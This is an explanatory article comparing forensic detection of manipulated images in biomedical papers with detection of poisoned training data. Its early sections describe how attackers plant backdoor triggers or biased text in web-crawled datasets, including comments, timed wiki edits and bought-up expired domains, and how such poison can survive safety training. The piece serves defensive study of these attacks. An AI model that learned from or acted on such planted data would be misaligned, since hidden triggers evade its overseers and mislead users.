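# What scientific image-fraud forensics can teach about detecting poisoned training data

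## What do image fraud and data poisoning have in common?

Scientific image forensics means examining pictures in research papers for signs that they do not show what the paper claims. Much of the work is in biomedicine, where photographs of cells, tissues and proteins serve as evidence. Much of it also involves looking for inappropriate duplication, where the same image, or part of it, is presented as the result of different experiments.

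In computer security, poisoning training data means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how a model trained on them behaves. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give the example of a phrase that makes a language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Other poison needs no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested text meant to make a model favour one car maker over another.

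### What a figure is evidence of

Unlike a bar chart, which summarises measurements, a photograph in a biology paper is often the measurement itself. The first principle in the US Office of Research Integrity's guide *"Forensic Images Samples" for the quick examination of scientific images* is that images in science are frequently data. The question is then whether altering a picture falsifies the data.

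A Western blot is a laboratory image in which dark bands show the presence of particular proteins. *Blind spots on western blots* (Kroon, Breuer and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A researcher loads a mixture of proteins onto a gel, beside a marker made of proteins of known weight, and an electric current separates them by weight. The researcher then transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds an antibody that binds to the protein of interest, followed by a second antibody that binds to the first and makes it detectable. A band's position shows roughly how heavy the protein is, and its darkness shows roughly how much of it the sample held. Researchers usually add a control band too, often for beta-actin, which cells make in fairly steady amounts. If the control bands match across samples, uneven loading is a less likely explanation for differences in the other bands.

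Each blot is therefore evidence about one set of samples under one set of conditions. If a paper prints the same beta-actin strip for experiment A and experiment B, at most one of the two labels can be true, and readers have no control for the other experiment. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) often found this problem when they screened 20,621 papers by eye for *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*. They did not object to reusing one control in several figures from the same experiment, because the label is still true.

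The original image would settle many such cases, but readers rarely have it. Of the 551 neuroscience and cell biology papers that Kroon and colleagues examined, more than 90% showed only cropped blots. Most supplied no unprocessed version of any cropped blot (81% of papers in neuroscience and 92% in cell biology). An examiner working from the picture can only "de-authenticate" it, which is ORI's term for showing that it contains discrepancies. To show that a picture is authentic, or that a discrepancy amounts to falsification, an investigator needs the original data.

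### How builders make a public dataset

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, usually on text or images collected from the web. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular tasks by training it further on a smaller, selected dataset. Curation means selecting, filtering and removing items while building and maintaining a dataset. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and described its curation in unusual detail.

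The process starts with a crawl, in which software visits web pages and saves copies. Many builders leave this to Common Crawl, a foundation whose archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 such archives, running to the end of 2024, and extracted the readable text from the page code, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, documents of odd lengths, heavy repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion.

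Next, the builders removed duplicates. A program can reduce each text to a short code, and identical texts give identical codes, so finding exact copies takes little computation. Removing them left 12.8 billion documents. Removing near-duplicates, such as pages that differ only in a header or footer, left 9.8 billion, and a final pass over long repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The builders then sorted the documents by topic and estimated quality and chose how much of each group to include. They discarded low-scoring text and repeated some high-scoring text up to seven times before releasing the dataset, so a planted document that scored well could regain the copies that deduplication had removed.

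Image datasets are often distributed as lists of links. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one such dataset, LAION-5B, which has five billion image links with captions. Each user downloads the pictures later. Whoever controls a web address at the time of download controls the picture, and someone else can buy the address if its owner stops paying for it.

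Attackers can plant material in several ways. They can leave text on a page before the crawl, such as in a public comment, or change the picture behind a link that the maintainers have already listed. On sites such as Wikipedia, volunteers undo bad edits within minutes on average, but an edit made just before a scheduled snapshot stays in the snapshot even after they undo it. Planted material does not always reach a model. According to Graf and colleagues, planted text does so only if the page accepts outside content, the extraction software keeps the text, and the filters let it through.

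Builders influence the last two of these. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a dataset drawn from the German academic web and reports a setting that leaves out user comments at extraction. The dataset also keeps the addresses and dates at which the crawlers found each unique text. This is a simple form of provenance, the record of where an item came from and what was done to it.

### How to score a detector

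Suppose someone screens 1,000 items, of which 40 are bad, close to the 3.8% of papers in which Bik and colleagues found inappropriate duplication. The detector's numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Good items | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Recall is the share of bad items that the detector flags, 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags, 48 of 960, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, 36 of 84, or about 43%. So most of the items it flags are good, even though it catches most bad items and flags few of the good ones.

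With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is very small, precision shrinks almost in proportion to it. This matters for poisoning because Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed only 250 documents to compromise models of every size they tested in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. If 250 of the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo web pool were poisoned, the detector in the table would catch 225 of them and wrongly flag about 485 million others. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 43 million for even half of its alarms to be right.

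Nobody could review that many alarms by hand, but a dataset builder can drop the flagged documents without reviewing them. Ettinger and colleagues had already dropped 84.6% of their documents on fairly crude signals, and losing another 5% would matter little if those documents were ordinary. They may not be, since Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that filters tend to erase the experiences of marginalised people. At a journal, an alarm about a figure soon becomes a question about the conduct of named people, so a level of precision that a dataset builder can tolerate may be useless to an editor.

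Filling in the table also requires knowing which of the 1,000 items are actually bad. Bik and colleagues required three examiners to agree on each problem, which kept false alarms low, but they could not tell how many bad papers they had missed, so their recall is unknown. Researchers who test defences against data poisoning plant the poison themselves, so they can measure recall exactly, but only for the poison they planted, and a real attacker may use another kind.

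### Where the two problems meet and part

People looking for image fraud and people looking for poisoned data both search large collections for a few deceptive items, usually without the originals. But researchers know more about how common fraudulent images are than about how common poisoned data is. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

The missing original is slightly different in the two fields, though. A published blot should have a raw image in a laboratory, and an investigator who obtains it can compare the two. The rough counterpart for a dataset of image links is the picture at each link when the maintainers listed it. A planted comment has no such counterpart, because the web page really did carry the comment and even a perfect record of the page would contain it.

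A fraudster also has to produce a figure that editors, reviewers and readers will accept as a plausible result. That leaves something for a careful person to see. Bik and colleagues found duplicated images by eye, using only the colour controls in an ordinary image viewer. A poisoner, by contrast, aims to change a model. Graf and colleagues describe the "readers" of planted text as crawlers and eventually language models. Such text can look absurd and survive because nobody reads it, but it can also look ordinary. In their experiments, plainly worded questions and answers shifted the preferences of pretrained models almost as much as versions with conspicuous chat labels. A person who checks ordinary-looking text by eye, as Bik and colleagues checked images, may find nothing suspicious.

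Image faults and poisoning also differ in intent. Many image faults are probably honest errors, since a person assembling a figure can insert the same file twice. Bik and colleagues could not determine intent, but they thought honest error was the most likely explanation for simple duplications, which accounted for 230 of their 782 problem papers. They judged shifted, rotated or altered copies somewhat more likely to result from misconduct. Poisoning is deliberate by definition, but poisoned documents sit among an enormous amount of innocent copying. Exact copies made up 67% of the filtered Olmo pool. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that removing exact copies cut another public web dataset from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and the share of exact copies in *RefinedGAW* was 86%. Those last two projects matched texts by cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes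 if any bit of the file changes. An unexplained duplicate is therefore grounds for suspicion in a paper but normal on the web.

A paper also has named authors, who have employers and earlier publications. An investigator who finds one bad figure can check the same people's other work. Bik and colleagues did this and found problems more often than in their main sample. Names are weaker evidence when a paper mill is involved, a business that mass-produces fabricated or low-quality research papers and sells authorship of them. But many web pages name no author. The owner of a site did not write the comments on it, and the current owner of a web address may have no connection to whoever held it when a dataset listed it.

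Finally, a journal can correct or retract a paper, and later readers can find the notice. Deleting a poisoned document from a dataset does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. Graf and colleagues note that a repair may mean retraining from scratch, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and further safety training. Machine unlearning takes less computation than retraining and aims to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, but its user has to know which examples to choose. Planted behavior can also fade with further training. When Graf and colleagues gave their poisoned models ordinary instruction training, about 40% of the planted preference remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. However, even those two were small by current standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the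 planted preference, for one brand of car, was milder than a backdoor.

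## How do investigators find manipulated images in papers?

An investigation usually starts with a person looking at a figure. In her survey with two co-authors, Elisabeth Bik screened every paper, and the co-authors then independently reviewed each case she suspected. All three agreed on 90.4% of the papers she had selected.

### Three kinds of duplication

Bik and her co-authors sorted what they found into three categories. In a *simple duplication*, a paper presents identical panels, often beta-actin controls, as results from different experiments.

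In a *duplication with repositioning*, two images share a region, but one is shifted, rotated or mirror-reversed relative to the other. One paper showed what looked like the same blot twice, shifted by two lanes the second time and labelled as different proteins.

A *duplication with alteration* involves changes inside the image. Someone may have copied single bands or groups of cells, stamped one small area several times, or covered part of a picture with a rectangle of different background. The category also includes plots from flow cytometry, which measures cells one at a time, where two plots match in some regions but have dots added or removed in others.

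The survey classed each of the 782 problem papers by its most serious problem, which was repositioning in 356, alteration in 196 and simple duplication in the rest. It did not count cuts between lanes, which suggest that the lanes were not neighbours on the original gel, or "beautification", such as patching over a smudge where no band should be. Some journals forbid both, but neither necessarily makes the data wrong.

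### Changing the contrast

The background of a blot looks plain grey but contains faint speckle, streaks and scratches. A pasted patch brings its own speckle and may leave an edge. These details often differ from their surroundings by only a few of the 256 shades in an ordinary greyscale image, too little for most people to notice. Investigators change the contrast to spread those shades apart, which makes the details easier to see.

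One common adjustment is gamma correction, which replaces a pixel's brightness $v$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with $v^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, two nearly black pixels at 0.02 and 0.04 become 0.14 and 0.20, and the gap between them almost triples. Sabir, Nandi and colleagues (2021) used gamma correction to make lighter and darker versions of blots so they could find and mark the joins for *BioFors*, a collection of biomedical images for testing detectors.

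The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) has published routines for examining suspect images since February 2005, according to its *Forensic Tools*. Some replace shades of grey with a repeating cycle of colours, which makes neighbouring shades easy to tell apart. ORI's *Advanced Forensic Image Tools* recommends more cycles for faint features and fewer for small, sharp ones. The result can be disputed if an examiner keeps changing the settings, so the newer routines keep the original image in the file and record each step on top of it.

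Contrast adjustment cannot recover information that the authors have removed. A pixel with a brightness of 1 stays at 1 for any value of $\gamma$, so a background lightened to pure white may hide joins and faint bands. Kroon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to leave blot backgrounds light grey.

Repeated speckle can also have an innocent explanation. In the comments on Retraction Watch's *Forensics Friday* (2019), a quiz about a suspicious figure, a reader noticed the same noise behind several gels. Someone replied that the laboratory had scanned every gel inside the same dirty plastic sheet, although another reader doubted this. If the explanation was right, the noise came from the sheet and the gels were different.

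### Subtracting one image from another

When two panels look alike, an investigator can lay one over the other and subtract them. For images $A$ and $B$, the software calculates

$$D(x,y) = |A(x,y) - B(x,y)|$$

at every position. Equal pixels give zero, which appears as black. Photoshop calls this the "difference" mode, and f64 Academy's *What's the Difference with the Difference Blend Mode* recommends it to photographers for lining up layers. Forensic software works the same way. The video tutorial *How to Identify Small Differences Between Two Times in a Video*, from Forensic Focus, adds a gain control that brightens whatever is left after the subtraction.

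Investigators can compare two blots by lining up the images and subtracting one from the other. If the blots are copies, the result is almost entirely black, but an alignment error of one or two pixels leaves bright outlines around every band. Two different blots leave a messy remainder even if their bands have similar shapes, because their speckle differs.

Copies in published papers rarely cancel perfectly. Most journals publish figures as JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. If an author crops a copy and saves it again, the blocks fall in different places and slightly different detail is lost. A change of contrast leaves a faint version of the whole picture. ORI suggests comparing contours in that case, which are lines through points of equal brightness, like the height lines on a map. The lines may move when the contrast changes, but they keep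 their shape.

ORI's *Forensic Actions for Photoshop* compares two images using colour instead of subtraction. Dark features in both images turn red, shared background turns cyan, and anything in only one image appears black or white. The examiner can resize and rotate one image until the features line up.

### Letting software find the match

All of this depends on someone first noticing a suspicious pair of images. A paper in the BioFors collection contains 46 images on average, which makes more than 1,000 possible pairs, and each pair could match at many positions and angles.

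The simplest program compares an image with itself at every possible shift and counts how many overlapping pixels are identical. Koppers, Wormer and Ickstadt (2016) tested this in *Towards a Systematic Screening Tool for Quality Assurance and Semiautomatic Fraud Detection*, using an ORI practice image of 500 × 500 pixels that contained copied patches of weak noise. If the noise had used all 256 shades equally, about 980 pixels would have matched by chance at each shift. It used far fewer shades, so even the worst-matching shift had 15,020 matches. The shifts that lined up the copied patches stood out with more than 17,000, as did some very small shifts, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

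That margin is thin, and stricter tests did not widen it. When the researchers required whole blocks of 3 × 3 pixels to match, they no longer detected either copied patch, because no such block had survived unchanged. A third method, which tolerated differences in brightness, found only the larger patch. None of the three methods was designed to detect rotated or enlarged copies.

Most later software compares a limited number of distinctive points instead of trying every position. The best-known method is the four-step scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which the computer scientist David Lowe described in 2004.

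1. **Find distinctive points.** The program blurs the image by different amounts and looks for spots that stand out from their surroundings, such as the end of a band or a speck of dirt. It discards faint spots and points along straight edges, which it could not locate precisely.
2. **Describe each point.** It divides the area around the point into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. This gives 128 numbers. It measures the directions relative to the strongest one nearby, so rotating the image barely changes the description.
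3. **Match the descriptions.** For every point in one image, the program finds the most similar description in the other. It usually keeps the match only if the runner-up is clearly worse.
4. **Check the geometry.** It takes a few matches at random, works out which rotation, scaling and shift would explain them, and counts how many other matches fit. After many tries it keeps the largest group that agrees.

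The last step removes most accidental matches. Two unrelated blots may share many similar-looking points, but those points seldom line up under a single rotation, scaling and shift. No rotation turns a picture into its mirror image, so programs usually run the search again on a flipped copy to find mirrored duplicates.

### A rotated and cropped blot

Suppose a paper contains a blot panel A, 400 pixels wide and 120 high. Panel B, 300 by 120 pixels, appears three figures later under a different protein's name. The program finds five matches, with positions measured in pixels from the top left corner. (The example is invented.)

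| Match | Position in A | Position in B | Position in B that the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (120, 40) | (270, 90) | used for the fit |
| 2 | (200, 60) | (150, 60) | used for the fit |
| 3 | (280, 90) | (30, 15) | (30, 15) |
| 4 | (150, 70) | (226, 44) | (225, 45) |
| 5 | (60, 50) | (210, 85) | (360, 75), outside the panel |

Going from the first point to the second means moving 80 pixels right and 20 down in A, but 120 left and 30 up in B. That is one and a half times as far in exactly the opposite direction, so B would be a copy of A turned by 180° and enlarged by half. Adding the shift gives the complete rule:

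$$(x, y) \;\rightarrow\; (450 - 1.5x,\; 150 - 1.5y)$$

Any two matches fit some rule of this kind, because they supply four coordinates and the rule has four unknowns: the angle, the scale and the two parts of the shift. The evidence therefore comes from the other matches. The third fits exactly, and the fourth is one pixel off both horizontally and vertically. The program drops the fifth, which doesn't fit and probably joins two bands that only look alike.

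Applying the rule in reverse also shows where B came from. Its corners map to the corners of the rectangle in A that spans 100 to 300 pixels from the left and 20 to 100 pixels from the top. The examiner can turn B upside down, shrink it to two-thirds of its size, lay it over that rectangle and subtract. The examiner then checks the background closely, because bands from different experiments can look very similar but specks of dirt seldom do. If the specks vanish in the subtraction along with the bands, the examiner reads the captions. If the captions describe different experiments, the case is a duplication with repositioning.

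Four agreeing points would be weak evidence in practice. A help page from Proofig, a commercial image-screening service, shows a suspected blot duplication, mirror-reversed and at its original size, with 543 matches. Even with that many matches, the page recommends a filter that brings out the background so that a person can confirm the duplication.

Sabir and colleagues list several kinds of legitimate repetition that mislead software. Arrows, letters and scale bars look the same wherever they occur. Researchers often photograph one group of cells under several fluorescent stains and print the pictures side by side, along with a merged version. They also print enlarged details beside the original. In all these cases the software correctly reports a repeated image, and the examiner can tell only from the caption that the repetition is legitimate.

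### Learned similarity and searches across papers

A neural network can also learn what a manipulated copy looks like. Cicconet, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Image Forensics*, trained one at Harvard Medical School on groups of three pictures: an original microscope image, a distorted version of it and an unrelated image. The distortions included rotation, stretching, changes of contrast and small local edits. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. This one has 128 numbers for the whole image, whereas SIFT uses 128 for each point. The distance between images $I$ and $J$ is

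$$f(I,J) = \sum_{k=1}^{128} \alpha_k\,|C_k(I) - C_k(J)|$$

where $C_k$ is the $k$-th number in an image's embedding and $\alpha_k$ is a weight that the network also learns. Training pushes this distance to 1 or less for copies and above 1 for unrelated images.

After about 1,500 training steps, the network was right on 94% of 54 real cases. After about 5,000 steps, its accuracy had risen from 95% to 97% on artificial copies but fallen to 92% on the real cases, a drop of about one picture. Many of its errors involved changes of contrast, which people spot fairly easily.

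Accuracy around that level is too low for automatic accusations. If a program wrongly matched 5% of unrelated pairs, it would raise about 50 false alarms for a typical BioFors paper. Cicconet and colleagues proposed using their network to narrow down the images that people then examine.

Embeddings are particularly useful for searching many papers at once. Comparing every pair of the 47,805 images in BioFors would take about 1.1 billion comparisons. Instead, a program can compute each image's embedding once, store it in an index and compare a new image only with its nearest neighbours. A program can also index point descriptions. Sabir and colleagues cite a project that used SIFT to look for reused images in 760,000 papers, with people reviewing the candidates.

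Such searches find copies that a reviewer has almost no chance of noticing, because the other copy is in a different paper. Bucci (2018), in *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, examined every paper that the journal *Cell Death and Disease* published from 2010 to 2014. Twenty of the 2014 papers contained images that the same group had published before. His definition of reuse included copies that differed only in scale, rotation, stretching, cropping, contrast or brightness, or in one region covering at most 5% of the picture. Imagetwin, a commercial service, now checks submitted images against a large database of published ones. Such a search can find a copy only if its source is in the database.

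### Alterations that leave no copy

If someone erases a band and fills the gap with plain grey, there may be no duplicated region to find, but the filled area may still have noise that doesn't match the rest of the image. *Scientific Image Tampering Detection Based On Noise Inconsistencies* (Xiang and Acuna, 2020) presents a detector that looks for such mismatches.

One program for finding manipulated images first removes the picture's visible content and keeps the remainder, called the residual. It does this in several ways, such as subtracting a smoothed copy of the image from the original. It also saves the image again as a JPEG and subtracts the result, since a region with a different compression history loses a different amount of detail. The program then divides each residual into small patches and measures how unusual each patch would look in every other part of the image. A classifier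 uses those measurements to decide which patches someone has altered.

Xiang and Acuna reported that their program did better than general-purpose detectors, but they tested it on images they had altered themselves. They erased regions, blurred them, or pasted in material from other pictures. They also sharpened or recompressed the pasted regions to give them different noise, which is the clue the program looks for. A careful forger who copies a patch of background from the same blot leaves much less difference in noise.

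Compression can also produce false traces of manipulation because it adds blocky patterns to smooth areas. According to ORI, compression is not a good explanation if the odd pattern appears only over the scientifically important feature.

### What the newest detectors achieve

Researchers could not compare these methods properly until 2021, when BioFors gave them a common set of real cases. Its images come from 1,031 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. Sabir and colleagues marked 1,741 of the images as manipulated, starting from notes by Bik and her co-authors. They defined three tasks: finding a region that two images share, finding a region repeated within one image, and finding cuts or sharp transitions.

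Nandi and Natarajan (2026), in *BioTamperNet*, describe a neural network for all three. It divides each image into patches and calculates how similar every patch is to every other. Since a patch always resembles itself and its neighbours, the network multiplies each similarity by

$$K = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the patches and $\sigma$ sets how far the effect reaches. The result is zero for a patch compared with itself and close to the original similarity for distant patches. The network then favours pairs in which each patch is the other's best match, and marks both the source and the copy.

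*Rescind* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026), by the same two researchers, presents a larger collection of 581,865 images, most of them artificial forgeries for training. Its detector, Integscan, also takes a short text prompt suited to the type of image. The researchers tested it on real cases using the BioFors test images.

Both papers score detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If $TP$ and $FN$ are the bad items that a detector flags and misses, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the good items that it flags and passes, then

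$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The invented detector that caught 36 of 40 bad items and wrongly flagged 48 of 960 good ones would score 0.60.

| Detector, tested on BioFors | Shared by two images: image level | Shared by two images: pixel level | Repeated in one image: image level | Repeated in one image: pixel level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
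| SIFT | 0.142 | 0.132 | – | – |
| MONet, a neural network from 2022 | 0.438 | 0.410 | – | – |
| BioTamperNet | 0.701 | 0.526 | 0.701 | 0.534 |
| Integscan | 0.776 | 0.604 | 0.793 | 0.614 |

The image-level score measures whether the detector picks out the right images, and the pixel-level score measures whether it marks the right area. On blots alone, SIFT scored only 0.113 at image level. One likely reason is that bands look so alike that the best match is hardly better than the second best. On the same blots, BioTamperNet scored 0.672 and Integscan 0.755. Cuts remain harder to detect, with BioTamperNet scoring only 0.514 on them at image level.

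These are large improvements in a few years, but a score of 0.7 or 0.8 still means many errors. BioTamperNet produces false alarms in repetitive textures, such as clusters of cells, and struggles with densely stained blots. The *Rescind* paper also gives Integscan an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.4% for regions shared by two images. About one image in ten is manipulated in that part of BioFors, so an F1 score of 97.4% would correspond to a Matthews coefficient of roughly 0.97. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.776 in the same paper, and the lower figure is safer to rely on.

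BioFors tests how well a program finds manipulated images that people have already spotted. Of its 335 papers with manipulated images, 297 came from the notes of people who had searched by eye, and Sabir and colleagues found the other 38 by checking the rest. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a program would find forgeries that nobody has noticed.

### Images with no source

Searching for copied images works because forgers used to need an existing blot to make a convincing fake. In an interview for The Scientist's *Data Integrity in Scientific Research*, Bik described a paper mill that seemed to have pasted tadpole-shaped bands onto identical blot backgrounds. Investigators caught more than 400 of the mill's papers by spotting the repeated backgrounds. She expects AI-generated images to be much harder to detect.

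In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a generator of artificial blots so that other researchers could develop detectors against it. Each blot is a new image, so a search can't find an earlier copy. Three experts, two of them molecular biologists, failed to identify 81.3% of the 75 generated blots they inspected. But when asked to look for specific faults, they found unrealistic bands or backgrounds in 44% of them.

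Software did worse. The researchers ran six general detectors of AI-generated images on 360 fake blots that had passed a manual check for plausibility. The best detector, Effort, flagged 18.9% of them, but also 34.4% of genuine cropped blots from a laboratory. Three detectors flagged none of the fakes. The 120 versions of a method designed for artificial blots had a median accuracy of 49.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Imagetwin and Proofig flagged no images as AI-generated in a small sample.

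None of these tools had been trained on this generator's output. A detector that had been might do much better, though perhaps not on images from a new generator. A copy search could also catch a forger who used the same generated blot twice. But it can't catch fakes if each one is new, and it would also miss poisoned documents that an attacker wrote separately.

### Why a clean result cannot authenticate an image

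ORI's principle is that forensics can only "de-authenticate" an image, because each test detects only a particular kind of inconsistency. If two panels share the same specks of dirt, they cannot both be what their captions claim, unless there is an explanation like the dirty plastic sheet. A test that finds nothing rules out only the manipulations it would have caught.

How much a clean result is worth depends on the detector's recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$:

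$$\text{odds of a fake after a clean result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

For a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the fraction is about 0.11, so a clean result is quite reassuring. NPR, one of the six detectors in the *GAN-Blot* tests, flagged none of the 360 plausible fakes and none of 2,000 genuine blots. Its fraction is 1, so a clean result from it does not change the odds. An investigator facing an unknown method of forgery does not know $r$ and so cannot calculate the fraction.

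Even a perfect test of the pixels would miss some false images. If a researcher labels an unedited, unpublished photograph of one experiment as a photograph of another, only the laboratory's records could reveal it.

ORI treats a discrepancy in an image as only an allegation. Judging it requires the original data and someone who knows the experiment and the imaging equipment. If an image has already failed a test and the authors cannot produce the originals, ORI allows investigators to treat the missing originals as evidence of possible misconduct and as grounds for looking further.

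## How common are manipulated images, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Published estimates range from under 4% of papers to 40%. Nearly all come from biomedicine, and they mostly count inappropriate duplication, because a searcher can point to a duplicate.

### The main surveys

The largest survey is still from 2016. Bik and colleagues screened papers containing the term "Western blot" from 40 journals and found inappropriate image duplication in 3.8% of them. About 1% of all the papers screened contained an altered duplicate, the kind hardest to explain as an accident.

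That 3.8% is an average over journals with very different rates. The rate was 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, whose policy was to inspect every manuscript for manipulation before publication, and 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. The inspections probably explain part of the gap. But journals probably also differ in how many panels they print per paper, which the survey did not measure, and more panels mean more chances for a duplicate.

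The rate also changed over time, from below 2% for papers from 1995 to 2002 to 3.6% in 2003, and then remained close to 4% or above. Low resolution may have hidden some problems in the older figures, however. Almost 40% of the sample came from one journal, *PLOS ONE*, in 2013 and 2014, and a different mix of journals and years would have given a different average.

*Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) reports inappropriate duplication in 59 of 960 papers (6.1%) from *Molecular and Cellular Biology* between 2009 and 2016. This was another search by eye, according to Science Chronicle (2018).

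Sholto David, who investigates suspect images in published papers, checked another journal's whole back catalogue for his 2023 preprint, *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*. Of its 1,540 articles, 715 were research papers with relevant images, such as blots, tissue slides and photographs. He examined those by eye and then with the Imagetwin software, and found inappropriate duplications in 115, or 16%. In *Lashing out at Toxicology Reports*, David (2023) counts 24 of those 115 papers as having altered duplicates. That article is openly hostile to the journal's editor, and David alone judged every case. Gabrielson, in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, calls the single judge a potential source of bias and recommends three.

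Two other estimates began as systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and combine their results. In their review of animal studies of depression, Berrío and Kalliokoski had concerns about 19% of the studies with images (*Fraudulent studies are undermining the reliability of systematic reviews*, 2025). They screened 1,035 papers, according to a conference abstract on the project, *On the prevalence of inappropriate image duplications in preclinical depression studies* (2024). They checked the papers by hand with help from a machine-learning tool.

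The highest rate comes from research on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, set out to learn which treatments reduce the early brain injury that follows such a bleed. Hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals, but no treatment was effective in patients. This made them suspicious, so they dropped that question and checked the images.

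They first inspected the blots in a random sample of 80 papers by eye. They then ran all 608 papers through Imagetwin several times, and finally had the company compare the papers with one another. They found 250 suspicious papers. They cleared seven after hearing from authors or editors or looking more carefully, which left 243, or 40.0%. Four of the 243 had no suspicious images, only other problems such as signs of compromised peer review, so the rate for suspicious images is 39%.

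The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated from the counts as if each set of papers were a random sample. The intervals show how much of the variation could be due to chance.

| Papers | Method | Problem papers | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 journals, 1995–2014 | By eye | 782 of 20,621 (3.8%) | 3.5–4.1% |
| *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 2009–2016 | By eye | 59 of 960 (6.1%) | 4.8–7.8% |
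| *Toxicology Reports*, 2014–2023 | By eye, then Imagetwin | 115 of 715 (16%) | 14–19% |
| Animal studies of depression | By hand with software | 19% of those with images | – |
| Animal studies of subarachnoid haemorrhage | A sample by eye, all with Imagetwin | 243 of 608 (40%) | 36–44% |

Some reviewers now screen images routinely. In *Translational relevance of animal models available on brain arteriovenous malformations*, Keränen, Aquarius and colleagues (2026) ran Imagetwin on every paper they had selected. Their aim was to keep unreliable papers out of their review, not to estimate a rate.

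### Why the rates differ so much

None of the intervals overlap, so chance is not the main reason the estimates differ. They differ partly because the researchers chose different places to look. Bik and her co-authors started from a search term in 2016, whereas David picked a journal he describes as having a troubled reputation. Aquarius and colleagues began counting only after happening to find duplicates. People who start from a suspicion will usually find a higher rate, which is a poor guide to the rest of the literature.

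A few people can also account for much of a small field's rate. One researcher was the corresponding author of more than a tenth of the 243 haemorrhage papers, according to The Transmitter's *Image integrity issues create new headache for subarachnoid hemorrhage research*. Those papers would barely have changed the average in a sample of 20,621 papers.

The surveys also differ in whether they looked for reuse across papers. The 2016 survey compared images only within each paper. Aquarius and colleagues also compared papers with one another and with a database of published images, and found reuse between papers in 133 cases. They found overlaps within a single figure in 102 papers and between figures of the same paper in 39, and some papers may be in both groups. A search within single papers would therefore have found between 102 and 141 of the 608, or 17% to 23%. That is about half the headline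 rate but at least four times the 3.8% from 2016.

Estimates also depend on what counts as duplication. Morten Oksvold of Oslo University Hospital examined 120 papers from three cancer journals and reported duplicated images in 24.2%. Bik and colleagues objected that many of his cases showed the same experiment twice, which does not change the results. When they screened 427 papers from the same journals, they found a rate of 6.8%. Grens reports in *Widespread Data Duplication* that at least half of Oksvold's duplicates did come from different experiments. Halving his rate gives about 12%, and with only 120 papers, chance could account for much of the remaining difference between the two estimates.

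Counting everything a program flags would give an even looser estimate. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) uses a program called FigCheck but treats its output only as a sign of possible duplication.

The same software can give different results depending on when and how someone runs it. While Aquarius and colleagues were working, Imagetwin's database grew from 50 million to 75 million images and its detection algorithm improved, so they had to check the papers again. Users have also noticed that scanning a whole PDF can miss a duplicate that scanning one high-resolution figure reveals, or the other way round.

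### One count, two rates

The choice of denominator can more than double a rate without any change in what investigators found. In March 2023 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) began a year-long trial of Imagetwin on accepted manuscripts at all 15 of its journals. A specialist checked each flag by eye and then subtracted one image from the other in Photoshop. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, report duplications in 248 manuscripts. That supports two rates:

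$$\frac{248}{6{,}416} = 3.9\% \qquad\qquad \frac{248}{2{,}627} = 9.4\%$$

The two denominators are the number of accepted manuscripts and the smaller number that the staff screened with Imagetwin. The main text gives the rate as 3.9% of 6,416 accepted manuscripts. The abstract also gives 3.9%, but as a share of "accepted, eligible manuscripts screened with Imagetwin". The rate among screened manuscripts would be 9.4%. ASM accepts about 6,300 manuscripts in an average year, so 6,416 is probably the total for the year, including papers with no images to screen.

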